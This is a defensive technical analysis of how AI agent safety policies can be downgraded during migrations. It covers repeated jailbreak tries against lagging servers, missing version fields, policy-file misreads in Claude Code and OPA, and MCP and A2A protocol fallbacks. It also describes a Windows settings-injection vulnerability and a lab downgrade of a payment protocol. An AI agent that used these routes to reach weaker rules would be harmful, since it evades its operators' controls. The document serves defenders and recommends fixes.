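With $p = 0.03$, the attacker has an even chance of reaching a lagging server after 23 tries and about a 95% chance after 100. Assume that the rules always give the same answer to the same request, and that the old rules pass everything the new ones do. Then 1% of the test requests pass on any server, and another 19% pass only on a lagging one. After 100 tries each, the expected pass rate is $1\% + 0.95 \times 19\%$, or about 19%, compared with 20% for an attacker who controls the route.

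### What the calculation leaves out

The tries may not be independent. Some load balancers tie each session to one server, so an attacker's hundred tries in one session are all handled the same way. The chance of reaching the old rules stays at 3%, but anyone assigned to a lagging server gets them every time, and an attacker can keep opening new sessions. MCP's latest revision, from July, removed protocol-level sessions, so servers no longer need to keep a client's requests together (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That should make systems easier to run, but it could also make repeated tries closer to independent.

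Rate limits reduce $K$. With ten tries a day, the attacker has about a 26% chance of reaching a lagging server on the first day. Using ten accounts, or trying for ten days, brings the chance back to 95%.

Detection also depends on the route. An attacker who relies on random routing will usually be refused several times first, so the company can look for senders who repeat a refused request. Leaving out the version field can work on the first try, with no refusals in the log.

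The pass rates also count all harmful requests equally. If the 20% that the old rules allow are mostly requests for rude emails, the exposure is much smaller than if they include a request to send out the payroll file. A company could weight each request by the damage it would do, but attackers choose their requests rather than sampling from the test set. If the old rules allow even one request that gets the payroll file, an attacker who wants the file needs only that request, whatever the average pass rate is.

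A model trained to follow a rule may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. An automated judge found no failures when the model responded to each request once, but when it responded to each unchanged request 100 times, the judge found at least one failure for half of the requests. A cruder check, which counted any response without a refusal phrase as a failure, gave a figure of 100%, partly because it included incoherent and irrelevant responses.

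An average pass rate of 1% is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that one request in a hundred always passes and the rest never do, so repeating a request gains nothing. It could also mean that every request has a 1% chance on each try, in which case 63% would pass at least once in 100 tries under the new rules alone. If the old path sent 3% of those tries to a model that passes 20%, about 79% would pass at least once. Closing the old path would help in this second case, but most of the exposure would remain.

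Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the chance of success vary from request to request and estimated the spread from 100 tries on each. Their predictions for 1,000 tries had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded less often than another with one try but more often with fifteen. An operator who compares an old and a new model on single tries could likewise misjudge which one is weaker against a persistent attacker.

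### Ranking routes for repair

Manadhata and Wing rank entry points by how much damage an attacker can do through them and how much effort it takes to gain access. One entry point comes before another if it offers more damage for no more effort, or the same damage for less effort. This rule doesn't require anyone to invent probabilities. Applied to the office agent, it gives an order like this:

| Priority | Route | What the attacker gains | Effort |
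|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing version field | All of version 1 | Leave out one field |
| 2 | Old endpoint | All of version 1 | Find the address and log in |
| 3 | Parse error | All of version 1 | Find input that only the old parser accepts |
| 4 | Lagging server | All of version 1 | About 23 tries for an even chance |
| 5 | Cached policy | Version 1, if the gateway saved it | Disrupt the policy store |
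| Test first | Backup model | Unknown | Make the main model fail |

The order of the middle rows is a judgement and would change if, for example, the old endpoint were open to the public. The backup model has no rank because the company doesn't yet know what the older model permits. How long a fix takes also matters. Updating three lagging servers may take a few minutes, so there is little reason to leave it until fourth.

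Traffic volume is a poor measure of exposure. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) discusses a proposal to count only the parts of an attack surface that have seen use, and cautions that attackers may later use parts they have ignored so far. Logjam exploited a weak mode that thousands of sites supported but ordinary connections almost never used.

Operators who want a numerical score can adapt the one in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of the AI agent OpenClaw. For each exposed interface, the paper multiplies the measured probability of a successful attack by the importance of the affected resources, the gain in privileges and the length of time the weakness stays open, then adds up the results.

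The individual products can help to prioritize repairs, but the total can be misleading during a migration. Five of the office agent's routes can lead to version 1. If the company closes four, the total may fall sharply, but any attacker who can reach the fifth still gets the old rules. Until the last route closes, each repair only makes the old rules harder to reach, so repairs that close several routes at once deserve priority. For example, deleting version 1 from the policy engine would close the missing-field and parse-error routes, and also the old endpoint if it uses the same engine.

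## Converting policy files without losing rules

Closing a route to the old rules usually involves rewriting the file that holds them, and a careless rewrite can drop rules that both versions of the policy contain. A policy file takes effect only through its reader, the program that loads the file and applies the rules it recognises. During a migration, old and new readers often run alongside old and new files, so the operator has four combinations of reader and file to check.

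Vendors' documentation and changelogs show how real readers behave in these combinations, but how an attacker might use that behaviour is mostly inference. The closest to a confirmed attack route is a vulnerability a researcher found in Claude Code.

### Four combinations of reader and file

Suppose the office agent's old file has a field called `deny`, which prohibits opening the payroll folder and deleting shared files. The agent may do anything the field doesn't list. The new format renames the field `block`, keeps both prohibitions and adds a third against emailing outside addresses.

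| Reader | File | What the reader finds | Prohibitions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | `deny` | Payroll, deletion |
| Old | New | An unknown field, and no `deny` | None |
| New | Old | `deny`, which it may or may not still support | Payroll and deletion, or none |
| New | New | `block` | Payroll, deletion, outside email |

The second row is the dangerous one because the old reader skips fields it doesn't recognise, including `block`. It finds no `deny` field, so it treats the list of prohibitions as empty. The file is well formed, so the reader reports no error. The agent can then open the payroll folder, which both versions of the policy prohibit. Every route in the earlier calculation of the effective policy ended at version 1 or version 2, but this route ends with no rules. An attacker who reaches this route can therefore do more than the two versions together would permit.

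Improving the new reader doesn't help systems that still have the old one installed. The operator has to either upgrade every reader before sending out the new file or write the prohibitions under both the old and new names until no old readers remain.

The case in the third row is easier to control. The new reader's developers can translate `deny` into `block`, refuse the old file, or skip the unfamiliar field, which would repeat the old reader's mistake. Translation preserves the rules but adds a compatibility shim that someone must later remove.

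Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that many companies use to evaluate access rules, migrated its rule language, Rego, from v0 to v1. OPA's *Upgrading to v1.0* gives instructions for different mixtures of old and new producers, which package rules into bundles, and consumers, which load them. If all the producers have upgraded but some consumers haven't, authors keep writing rules that old consumers can read, and each bundle carries a marker that makes new consumers accept the old syntax. If some producers are also old, the upgrade can proceed only if the operator can set the `--v0-compatible` flag on both the new producers and the new consumers.

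Rego's move to version 1 is less risky than renaming a `deny` field, because much of the change concerns syntax. Version 1 requires the keywords `if` and `contains` in rules that could previously omit them. A new reader reports an error when an old rule lacks these keywords, whereas the office agent's old reader continues with an empty list.

Teams still have to decide whether to convert the rules or upgrade the server first. OSDU, a data platform for the energy industry, runs OPA with rules from several groups of authors. In its upgrade guide, OSDU sees advantages in converting the rules first, but warns that this wouldn't update rules created by other users, which might cause problems. It recommends running the new server with the compatibility flag.

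### Fields the reader doesn't recognise

Claude Code has also renamed a prohibition. Early versions kept it as a list called `ignorePatterns` in a configuration file that the program managed. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), the company moved the option to the newer settings file in June 2025 and removed the old option on October 4. On November 6 it announced that it had converted `ignorePatterns` in the project configuration to deny rules. The changelog doesn't establish whether any project lost its restrictions in the intervening month, but the order of the steps makes that possible. Converting the remaining entries before removing support for them would have avoided the risk.

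Losing a permission is usually safer than losing a restriction. Anthropic's desktop app renamed a setting that lets Claude run code to analyse attached files, from `chatCodeExecutionEnabled` to `chatAdvancedFileAnalysisEnabled`. Anthropic says the feature is off by default, so an organisation that forgets to update its file loses it, and its staff are likely to ask why.

That reasoning fails for some allowlists. According to Anthropic's documentation, an empty `allowedMcpServers` list in Claude Code blocks every tool server, but a missing list allows them all. If a conversion misspells the field's name and the program reading the file ignores the misspelled field, Claude Code can use any server instead of only the few that were approved. The designer of a new format can prevent this by treating a missing list as an empty one.

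A program that reads policy files could reject any file that contains an unknown field. This would catch misspellings and renamed prohibitions, but it would also stop an older version of the program from loading a file because of a new colour theme. Ignoring unknown fields is common because it lets a company distribute one file to machines running several versions. This is reasonable for display settings, but it is a poor way to handle prohibitions.

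Warnings are suitable when the program reading a policy file can't tell whether an entry is a mistake. Since version 2.1.166, released in June 2026, Claude Code has warned at startup about deny rules that name an unknown tool. The name might be misspelled, so that the rule protects nothing, or it might belong to a tool that the machine doesn't have, which is harmless. In July Anthropic added a similar warning for path rules written for the `Write`, `NotebookEdit` and `Glob` tools, and told users to write them for `Edit` or `Read` instead. A startup warning is of little use on a server where nobody watches the program start.

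A format can also let authors mark the fields that software must understand when it reads a file. Website encryption certificates work this way. Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise an extension marked "critical". But this protection works only if the software already understands the mark.

Minimum-version settings have the same problem. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) describes two settings, introduced in version 2.1.163, that stop the program from starting if its version is outside a range an administrator chooses. Versions older than 2.1.163 can't enforce either setting. An operator who relies on the settings to exclude old versions therefore needs another way to remove those released before 2.1.163, such as the software that manages company laptops.

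### Files with no version

A file written before a format had versions can't contain a version number. Reading such a file under the oldest rules is correct as long as nobody changes the file. It becomes a problem when somebody adds a newer feature without adding a version number.

Amazon's access policies can fail this way because a policy that omits the `Version` element defaults to the 2008 language, which treats variables as literal text. The element, which selects the newer 2012 language, is optional in AWS's published grammar.

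Suppose a company adds two rules to an old policy that has no version. One lets employees open the folder with their name, and the other prohibits them from approving expense claims filed under their own name. Both rules use a variable for the employee's name, and under the documented treatment of variables in such a policy, neither rule matches anyone. Employees who can't open their folders complain the same morning. But if another rule lets employees approve claims in general, they can now approve their own and may never mention it, so user complaints are a poor test of a conversion.

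AWS explains that the `Version` element identifies the policy language, while a "policy version" is the revision AWS saves whenever a customer edits a managed policy. An administrator who sees a new policy version in the console could therefore wrongly conclude that the policy uses the new language.

AWS advises customers to include the 2012 version in every policy and not to use the older version when updating existing policies. Rejecting every unversioned policy would break ones that work as intended, and changing the default could change what they mean. A less disruptive option is to keep evaluating old unversioned policies but refuse to save an edited one until the author chooses a version. If that is too strict, the policy editor could instead warn about any variable in an unversioned file.

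OPA keeps the version outside the individual rules. Since v0.64.0, a bundle's manifest, which describes its contents, can specify the Rego version for the whole bundle and list exceptions for particular files. This helps users who can't control the flags on the machines that load their bundles. Open Policy Agent's *OPA v0.64.0* specifies that the bundle's version takes precedence over the operator's compatibility flag, so the flag sets a default but doesn't pin the version, and whoever builds the bundle chooses the Rego version. In OPA this affects how the program parses rules, but in a system like the office agent, where the version also selects the permissions, the same arrangement would let whoever writes a file choose the old policy.

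Fallback options can keep old policy languages in use for a long time. Conftest, a tool that checks configuration files against Rego rules, switched its default to Rego v1, but its developers promised to keep the flag for v0 "indefinitely", according to release notes reproduced by NewReleases.

NVIDIA changed the rule language of NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for restricting what a chatbot does, from Colang 1.0 to 2.0. Colang 1.0 makes loaded conversation flows active by default, while Colang 2.0 runs a flow only if the developer's code starts or activates it. The greater risk in this migration is therefore that a developer could convert a safety rule correctly, load it without an error and still leave it switched off. This is an inference from the design of the two languages, and triggering each safety rule once after conversion would show whether it runs.

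### Old and new files read together

Operators often install a new policy file before deleting the old one. While both files exist, the rules that apply depend on whether the program reading them combines the files or chooses one.

Claude Code lets an organisation split its policy into fragments, which the program merges in alphabetical order. A later fragment replaces single values from earlier ones, but lists accumulate. Suppose an administrator converts the policy by adding a new fragment. The new default model replaces the old one, yet every old permission remains. More generally, let the old file permit the actions $A_1$ and prohibit $D_1$, and let the new file permit $A_2$ and prohibit $D_2$. If prohibitions override permissions, the merged policy permits

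$$(A_1 \cup A_2) \setminus (D_1 \cup D_2),$$

although the operator intended $A_2 \setminus D_2$.

Old prohibitions survive the merger, which may inconvenience people but is otherwise harmless. Old permissions also survive unless something prohibits them. For example, if the office agent's old file permits email to any address and the new file permits email to company addresses, the merged policy still permits email to any address. Outside email stays permitted until the operator explicitly prohibits it or removes the old file.

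A program that picks one policy source can drop rules held in the others. An organisation can send Claude Code's managed settings, which users can't override, from a server, through device-management software or in a file on each machine. Anthropic explains that, by default, Claude Code takes the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose a company has fifty rules in a file and wants to move them to the server. As a trial, it sends a single setting from the server. Because the server outranks the file, most of the fifty rules stop applying. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped.

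A bug in Claude Code once had a similar effect. The developer site VibecodedThis reported that the program ignored a restriction on network access and another on reading files if a higher-ranked source had no section for the sandbox, which limits what commands can reach. Anthropic fixed the bug, and according to its current documentation, the program reads both restrictions from every administrator's source.

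Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to tell Claude Code to merge the sources instead. The program then applies the strictest value of each lock, but it also adds permissions from lower-ranked sources. Anthropic advises using this mode only if an administrator controls every source below the top one.

A policy reader could avoid the ambiguity by refusing to start when both an old and a new file are present, but this would cause outages during a rollout because the new file rarely arrives at the moment the old one disappears. The reader can instead apply the prohibitions from both files and only the permissions that both grant. This is the interim policy $P_1 \cap P_2$ from the previous section, except that the reader calculates it instead of the operator. Staff may temporarily lose some permissions, so the reader should also warn that the old file is still there.

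Anthropic applied a related principle to Claude Code's cloud sessions in November 2026. If a session moves to another machine and some of its deny or ask rules can't move with it, Claude Code drops the session's allow rules, so the user may have to approve actions again.

### Parse errors that weaken a refusal

Rejecting a broken policy file is safe only if the program then stops. If it continues without the file, one mistake disables every rule in it. Until June 8, 2026, a single invalid entry in settings sent from a server could make Claude Code silently discard all of those settings. It now applies the valid entries and reports the error. The sandbox settings had the same weakness for longer. Before version 2.1.283, an invalid value in most parts of the sandbox section made the program drop everything in that section except the credential rules.

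Today the response depends on the fault. The following table covers settings that an organisation deploys in a file.

| Fault | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The file isn't valid JSON, the text format it uses | Refuses to start, even if another source has a valid policy |
| The deny list is unreadable | Applies no allow rules from that policy until somebody repairs the list |
| A setting with one restrictive value, such as `disableAutoMode`, is invalid | Uses the restrictive value |
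| `disableAllHooks` is invalid | Drops the setting and warns |
| The required program version is invalid | Drops the setting |
| The file is empty | Treats it as a file with no settings |
| The operating system denies access to the file, and no other administrator's source supplies a policy | Starts without the policy |

Withholding the allow rules when the deny list is unreadable is a good compromise. The program still runs, but nobody gets a permission without the restrictions its author wrote alongside it. The `disableAllHooks` row is a justified exception. Hooks are programs that run at fixed points in a session, and an organisation may use them to check the agent's actions. Turning off all hooks would remove those checks, even though it looks like the strict choice.

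The cases in the last two rows are easy to miss when a conversion is automated. A script that creates the new file but fails before writing to it leaves an empty policy. A script that sets the wrong access rights can leave a correct policy that Claude Code isn't allowed to open. In both cases the syntax is valid and Claude Code starts, though it records a denied read in its diagnostics.

Claude Code tolerates single malformed rules and, in user or project settings, whole files with invalid JSON. According to Anthropic, an interactive session offers to repair the invalid file, exit, or continue without the broken settings. A non-interactive run skips the file and continues, so a conversion error that a developer would notice in an interactive session can go unnoticed in an automated job.

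A parser can also fail on a command the agent tries to run, even when the policy file is intact. In version 2.1.90 of Claude Code, released on April 1, 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault it described as "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". The changelog gives no further detail, but this probably means that when the program couldn't parse a command, it fell back to a check that enforced deny rules less strictly, for instance by asking the user instead of refusing.

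The fix was to the tool that runs commands in PowerShell, a shell used mainly on Windows. Press coverage linked it to a separate report about the tool for Bash, the usual shell on Linux. But the full release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, mention only PowerShell for this fix and don't establish that it addressed the flaw reported in the Bash tool.

Asking the user to approve a command that the program couldn't parse is weaker than refusing it, even if the user is careful. The user may also find the command hard to interpret, and may have approved dozens of harmless ones that day. An attacker who can influence the command could deliberately make it hard to parse. Refusing every unparseable command would block some legitimate work, since shells accept many unusual forms of syntax. Ignoring the failure and running the command would defeat the deny rules.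 A reasonable middle course is to refuse if the command contains anything that a deny rule mentions, and to ask about the rest.

Anthropic has since reduced the ways a denied call can turn into a request for approval. Since November 2026, a broad deny rule has overridden a session's ask rule for one exact command. Administrators can also use a new setting, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, to refuse any call that would otherwise wait for approval, which is useful for agents that run unattended.

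### File locations that should no longer matter

Claude Code on Windows originally loaded an organisation's settings from a folder under `C:\ProgramData`. On December 3, 2025, Anthropic made the program prefer a folder under `C:\Program Files` if it existed. The old location remained as a fallback path for a hundred days. Anthropic deprecated it on January 9, 2026, and removed it on March 13, in version 2.1.75.

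Loading settings from `ProgramData` also created a security hole. Mondoo's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx*, explains that ordinary users can create folders there by default and that Claude Code didn't check who owned the settings folder. Someone with a limited account could create the folder and add a malicious settings file, which Claude Code would load for anyone who started it on that computer. The attack required a shared Windows computer and a victim who started Claude Code afterwards. MITRE's *CVE-2026-35603* (2026) lists every version before 2.1.75 as affected. OSV's *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx* (2026) rates the severity as high under version 3 of the standard scoring system and medium under version 4.

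An attacker using this vulnerability supplies the rules rather than downgrading the program to legacy ones. The vulnerability existed before the migration, and the migration alone didn't close it because the program still checked the old folder when the new one was missing. The exposed machines therefore probably included those of companies that had never deployed managed settings and had no reason to follow the change.

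Removing an old location can lose rules too. If an administrator never moved the file, version 2.1.75 no longer reads it, and Claude Code doesn't treat a missing file at the new location as an error, so the company would have no policy from that source. Anthropic told administrators that they had to migrate their files, but a notice doesn't reach everyone. Similarly, when a later change to Anthropic's desktop app removed an old web address from which devices fetched their settings, Anthropic noted that any device still using that address "now gets no settings".

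The reader can check whether a file exists in the old location without applying its contents. If the file is in a folder that only administrators can change, refusing to start is reasonable, because the file is probably a policy that somebody forgot to move. In a folder like the one under `ProgramData`, a warning to the administrator is better, because refusing to start would let any user of the computer stop everyone else from working by creating a file. Claude Code already makes a similar distinction for settings in the Windows registry, where a malformed value that an ordinary user can edit produces a notice but never prevents the program from starting.

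### How tolerant a policy reader should be

Jon Postel, an early internet engineer, included the robustness principle in a 1980 specification of the TCP protocol. Programmers in different organisations were writing software from imperfect specifications, and a program that broke off contact at every small deviation could have communicated with few others. Some similar reasons for tolerance apply to policy files. A large company may run many versions of a reader at once, and if one is strict, a misplaced comma could cause an outage for every employee. Operators who suffer such an outage may decide to stop using the policy. Anthropic evidently considered this risk. One sandbox setting stops sessions from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, but the program drops that setting if its value is invalid, so that a typing error can't block sessions across a whole company.

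In RFC 9413, Thomson and Schinazi object to the robustness principle and recommend that developers correct the specification and the faulty software instead of tolerating errors. This advice is easier to follow for policy files than for the internet at large, because one organisation often writes the file and runs the software that reads it, so it can find and correct a bad entry the same day. It is harder to follow on a platform such as OSDU, where the rules come from many authors.

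The direction of an error matters a great deal in a policy file, whereas it matters little when the aim is only to keep programs working together. If a policy reader drops a permission, somebody can't do their work and reports it, but if it drops a prohibition, the agent works as well as before and can also do something harmful. A policy reader can therefore tolerate errors as long as each one leaves the agent with fewer permissions. Claude Code's treatment of unreadable deny lists meets this condition, but the office agent's old reader doesn't. The condition is harder to apply to a setting like `disableAllHooks`, because a developer has to consider what else the strict value would switch off.

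### A safe conversion procedure

The steps below combine the documented cases with the precautions they suggest. No published experiment has measured the procedure as a whole.

1. List every reader and every copy of the policy file, with their versions. Add an explicit version to each old file before changing any of its rules, after checking that the current readers accept one.
2. Give the oldest reader a test file in the new format, on a machine with no real data, and attempt an action that the file prohibits. If the action succeeds, that reader must never receive the new file.
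3. Upgrade the readers first. Exclude any that remain by a method that doesn't depend on their cooperation, such as withdrawing their credentials.
4. Convert the file, load it in the new reader and list the rules that the reader has actually accepted. Match every old prohibition to a new one or record why it has gone. An editor's validation isn't enough for this, because the published description of a format can lag behind the program, as Anthropic warns about its own.
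5. If old readers have to stay in use, write each prohibition in a form that both versions enforce, and hold back new permissions. OPA has a check for part of this job. According to Open Policy Agent's *v0 Backwards Compatibility*, its `--v0-v1` option tests whether rules are compatible with both versions of the syntax.
6. Replace the old file in a single operation instead of adding the new one beside it. Keep the backup somewhere that no reader looks.
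7. On each machine, attempt a harmless action that only the new policy prohibits, and another that both versions prohibit. Run the same attempts in an automated job. A status display may confirm that the program opened the file, but a refusal confirms that it applied the rule.
8. Once no old files remain in use, make the reader reject files that are unversioned or in the old format, and delete the code that translated them. Have it report any file that later appears in the old location, without loading it.

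## Negotiating protocol versions between agents and tools

A company can usually replace its own policy files, but its agent may depend on tools and other agents that belong to someone else. Most of this traffic uses two protocols. In MCP, a client inside the agent's software sends a server a request to run a tool. In Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, one agent hands a task to another, often at a different company. Both protocols have had new versions that break compatibility with older software, and both offer ways to keep that software working.

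Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) warn in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that supporting deprecated protocol versions can itself create new ways to attack a system. They cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about fifteen months after the protocol's launch. The early internet took roughly two decades to reach that size. With so many servers, old ones are likely to remain in use for some time. It is still an inference that attackers could use their fallbacks against an AI safety policy, and the closest experiment is a laboratory attack on a payment protocol.

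### MCP's two eras

The Model Context Protocol specification calls software legacy if it relies on the opening handshake, modern if it follows the revision of July 28, 2026, and dual-era if it supports both. Its compatibility matrix gives these outcomes:

| Client | Server | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modern | Modern | Works under the modern rules |
| Modern | Legacy | Fails, although some servers may process a request under the legacy rules |
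| Dual-era | Modern | Works under the modern rules |
| Dual-era | Legacy | Works under the legacy rules after the client falls back |
| Legacy | Modern | Fails |
| Legacy | Dual-era | Works under the legacy rules |
| Legacy | Legacy | Works under the legacy rules |

The matrix has no row for a dual-era client and a dual-era server. They should use the modern rules, because the client tries the modern opening message first and the server follows the client's opening message. This pair is the most exposed to a downgrade attack, since both sides support the new revision but still accept the old one. If the server is modern only, an attacker who makes the client fall back causes only a failed connection.

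A legacy client connecting to a dual-era server is more common than it sounds, because the official TypeScript client uses the old handshake by default. Two fully updated programs can therefore use the old rules without an attacker.

### How the client chooses an era

In automatic mode, the TypeScript client first sends a probe request, `server/discover`, to find out which versions the server supports. A modern server replies with a list. If the server doesn't support the version the client offered, it returns a specific error with the versions it does support, and the client picks one of those without falling back.

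The client treats almost any other reply as a sign of an old server. According to the Model Context Protocol migration guide, anything it doesn't "positively recognize as modern" leads to the legacy handshake, apart from a set of failures that the developers have excluded. The main outcomes are:

| Result of the probe | What the client does |
|---|---|
| A valid list of versions | Uses the modern era |
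| A recognised modern error listing other versions | Retries with a shared modern version |
| HTTP status 400 with an empty or unrecognised body | Falls back |
| HTTP status 401 or 403 (access refused) | Signs in if it can, otherwise reports an authorisation error |
| HTTP status 5xx (server failure) | Reports an error |
| A successful HTTP status with an unusable body | Reports an error |
| No answer over HTTP | Reports a timeout |
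| No answer over stdio | Falls back |
| The server program exits during a stdio probe | Falls back |
| An unexplained cross-origin failure in a browser | Falls back |

With stdio, the client starts the server as a program on its own machine and exchanges messages with it directly. Some old stdio servers never answer an unfamiliar request, so a missing reply is weak evidence that the server is old. Over HTTP, a missing reply more often means an outage.

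This is a clear improvement on the browser retry behind POODLE, which any failed connection could trigger. An attacker who drops the probe on its way to a web server causes an error instead of a fallback to an old version. HTTPS also stops an outsider from forging the 400 reply that would cause a fallback. A company's own proxy can still send that reply, because it may decrypt the traffic and reject a request type it doesn't recognize. Anyone who controls or can misconfigure that proxy could keep every client that negotiates automatically on old protocol versions.

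The browser exception is harder to defend. Browsers stop a web page from reading another site's replies unless that site permits it, and many 2025 servers have lists of permitted headers that predate the new ones. The client falls back to reach those servers. But browsers generally give a script the same vague error for a blocked request as for a failed connection, so someone who can drop the probe may be able to cause a fallback after all. Nobody appears to have tested this against the library.

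Over stdio, an attacker who controls the machine has easier options than a downgrade. But an overloaded machine could still delay a modern server's response past the timeout, and the client would then treat the server as old. This mistake is hard to diagnose because the library runs the stdio probe on a disposable copy of the server and discards that copy's error output. It uses a copy because some old servers exit when they receive an unfamiliar request.

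In an earlier draft of the specification, the Model Context Protocol project told clients using stdio to fall back when they received one error code, "method not found". The final text forbids clients from relying on a single code, because old servers return different errors or none. This change lets clients work with more old servers, but it also means that more kinds of fault lead to the old rules.

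### Defaults, pins and remembered answers

The official libraries have different defaults. Unlike the TypeScript client, the Python client falls back automatically unless a developer changes the setting, according to the Model Context Protocol guide to that library. The guide to the Ruby library describes the same default. A company's agents may therefore connect to the same server under different rules if they are written in different programming languages.

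A developer can rule out fallback by pinning the client to the July revision. In TypeScript, a pinned client still sends the probe and refuses to connect if the server doesn't offer that revision. In Python, a pinned client sends no probe and relies on the developer to know what the server supports. An old server that doesn't check whether a handshake came first may then accept a modern tool call and run it under the legacy rules, so a Python pin controls only what the client sends, not how the server treats it. For this reason, MCP's specification recommends probing even for modern-only clients.

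On the server side, the TypeScript library's standard HTTP handler accepts both legacy and modern requests by default, but the option `legacy: 'reject'` makes it refuse legacy ones. Of these controls, only this option constrains a hostile caller, who can write a legacy request directly regardless of what the company's own clients do. The version pin in Ruby's server could mislead an operator, because it limits only the versions available through the handshake and leaves the modern route open.

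Clients can also remember a server's era to avoid repeating the probe. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends remembering it for as long as the server program runs or, over HTTP, for as long as the client uses that web address. It also lets clients keep the answer across restarts and probe again if that answer stops working.

If an agent mistakes an old server for a modern one, the server usually rejects its first request. But if it mistakes a dual-era server for a legacy one, the error can last indefinitely. Suppose a faulty proxy blocks the office agent's probe one morning and the agent records its mail server as legacy. The proxy recovers by noon, but the agent keeps opening the old handshake, and the dual-era server keeps accepting it. Because no failure triggers a new probe, an attacker would need to interfere only once to keep the agent on the old protocol.

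The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide to the TypeScript library warns about this and advises developers to date each stored legacy answer and stop using it after a set period. Browsers, by contrast, store the stronger mode when they remember a site's HTTPS-only rule. An MCP client could also favor the stronger mode by keeping "modern" answers for months and "legacy" answers for a day.

### What an attacker gains from the old era

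How much an attacker gains by forcing a fallback depends on which safeguards exist only in the newer protocol versions. The table compares the main safeguards, and where behaviour depends on the software, it shows how the TypeScript library behaves.

| Safeguard | Legacy era | Modern era |
|---|---|---|
| The server checks request headers against the body | Not required | Required |
| The client ignores requests that the server initiates | No | Yes |
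| The protocol has no session identifier to steal | No, servers may issue one | Yes |
| The client checks which server authorised it | If the developer enables it | If the developer enables it |
| The client ties credentials to the server that issued them | If the developer enables it | If the developer enables it |
| HTTPS encrypts the connection | If the operator uses it | If the operator uses it |

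Of these, the header check is the most useful for an attacker to bypass. The announcement of Model Context Protocol's July revision promoted the new headers as a way for gateways to authorise requests as well as route them. Suppose a gateway reads the tool's name from the header, and permits the office agent's search tool but blocks its deletion tool. A modern server would reject a request whose header and body name different tools, but under the legacy rules the gateway could approve the search tool while the server runs the deletion tool.

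The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that a gateway enforcing policy on these headers reject any request with an older version or no version. This works only if the server also treats the requests the gateway accepts as modern. pgEdge had to make its server check the header for this reason. Operators of other dual-era servers can test the same case by sending a harmless request with a modern header and no version in the body.

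The restriction on server requests prevents a malicious server from starting an exchange, but the server can still make requests once the agent calls it. In the legacy era, a server can contact the client to ask the user a question or to have the agent's model write something. A modern client drops such messages, but a modern server can put the same requests in its reply to a tool call. By default, the TypeScript client passes them to the same code that handles legacy requests and continues for up to ten rounds.

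Authorisation is easy to misjudge because the same revision of the specification tightened it. When an agent signs in to a tool, it receives a code from an authorisation server and exchanges the code for credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to check the server's stated identity, if there is one, before the exchange. The TypeScript library offers this check for both eras, but a developer has to switch it on. The check therefore depends on the developer's setting, even when an attacker forces the old era or an operator moves to the new one.

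pgEdge's server, for instance, supports the July revision but doesn't state its identity when it authorises a client, and its own clients don't check for one. Its developers record this as a known gap that has no effect while those clients use only pgEdge's authorisation server.

A modern connection can also contain an older fallback. The July revision deprecated a method for clients to register themselves automatically with an authorisation server, and replaced it with a document that the client publishes about itself. The old method remains for servers that can't read the document. pgEdge's server is one of them, so even a fully modern client has to use the deprecated method to register with it.

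The new era also has risks that the old one lacked. *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the security company Akamai concluded this before the final release. For example, without sessions, a modern server that needs to remember something between steps can send the information to the client and receive it back with the next request. The client could alter it before returning it, so the TypeScript guide tells developers to sign it and check the signature. A server that skips this step may be less secure in the new era than in the old one.

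### The nearest documented attack

Nobody appears to have published an attack that uses MCP's own fallback between eras. The closest case concerns the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's system that lets agents buy things. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) moved a payment session from version 0.2 to version 0.1. They did this on a test system they built because no complete public deployment was available.

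A shopping agent finds a merchant by reading its agent card, a document that lists the merchant's address and the protocols it supports. In the demonstration, an attacker on the discovery path supplies a false card. The card's name for the payment protocol is almost identical to the real one, and the agent accepts the name because it compares names loosely. The attacker's endpoint supports only version 0.1, so the session loses the newer version's protection against reused payment approvals. The agent's later signature checks still pass because the switch happens before there is anything to sign.

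The experiment shows that an attacker can downgrade an agent protocol through its discovery step, but only if the client accepts an unverified card and matches the protocol's name loosely. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the client require an exact match against a pinned name or a signed card, and abandon the purchase if the match fails. They didn't measure how many real shopping agents have these weaknesses.

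Pinning a protocol version doesn't pin the server's software either. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), a comparison that predates MCP's July revision, notes that the lack of version pinning or mandatory signing makes it easy to redeploy an older MCP server and bring back flaws its developers had fixed. An old build that supports the current protocol would pass every check described above. MCP servers can report their software version, but the TypeScript guide warns developers not to base security decisions on it.

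### A2A's missing header and signed cards

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, A2A clients must send a version header with every request, and an agent treats a missing header as version 0.3 rather than the latest version. The office agent's shim treats a missing field the same way.

An agent that supports only version 1.0 refuses the request with a version error. To serve old clients, its operator has to advertise a second interface marked 0.3 and turn on a compatibility setting, whereas MCP's TypeScript handler opens an old route by default. Once the setting is on, any caller can reach the 0.3 rules by leaving out the header. As with MCP's missing header, this matters only if some safeguard applies to 1.0 requests alone, and no published test has established how often that is the case.

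A company that runs both versions also has to check its monitoring. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that version 1.0 renamed the values that describe a task's progress, so "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A monitor that looks only for the 0.3 names could miss every 1.0 task, and vice versa. This is the mismatch between reader and file from the previous section, but it affects messages in transit.

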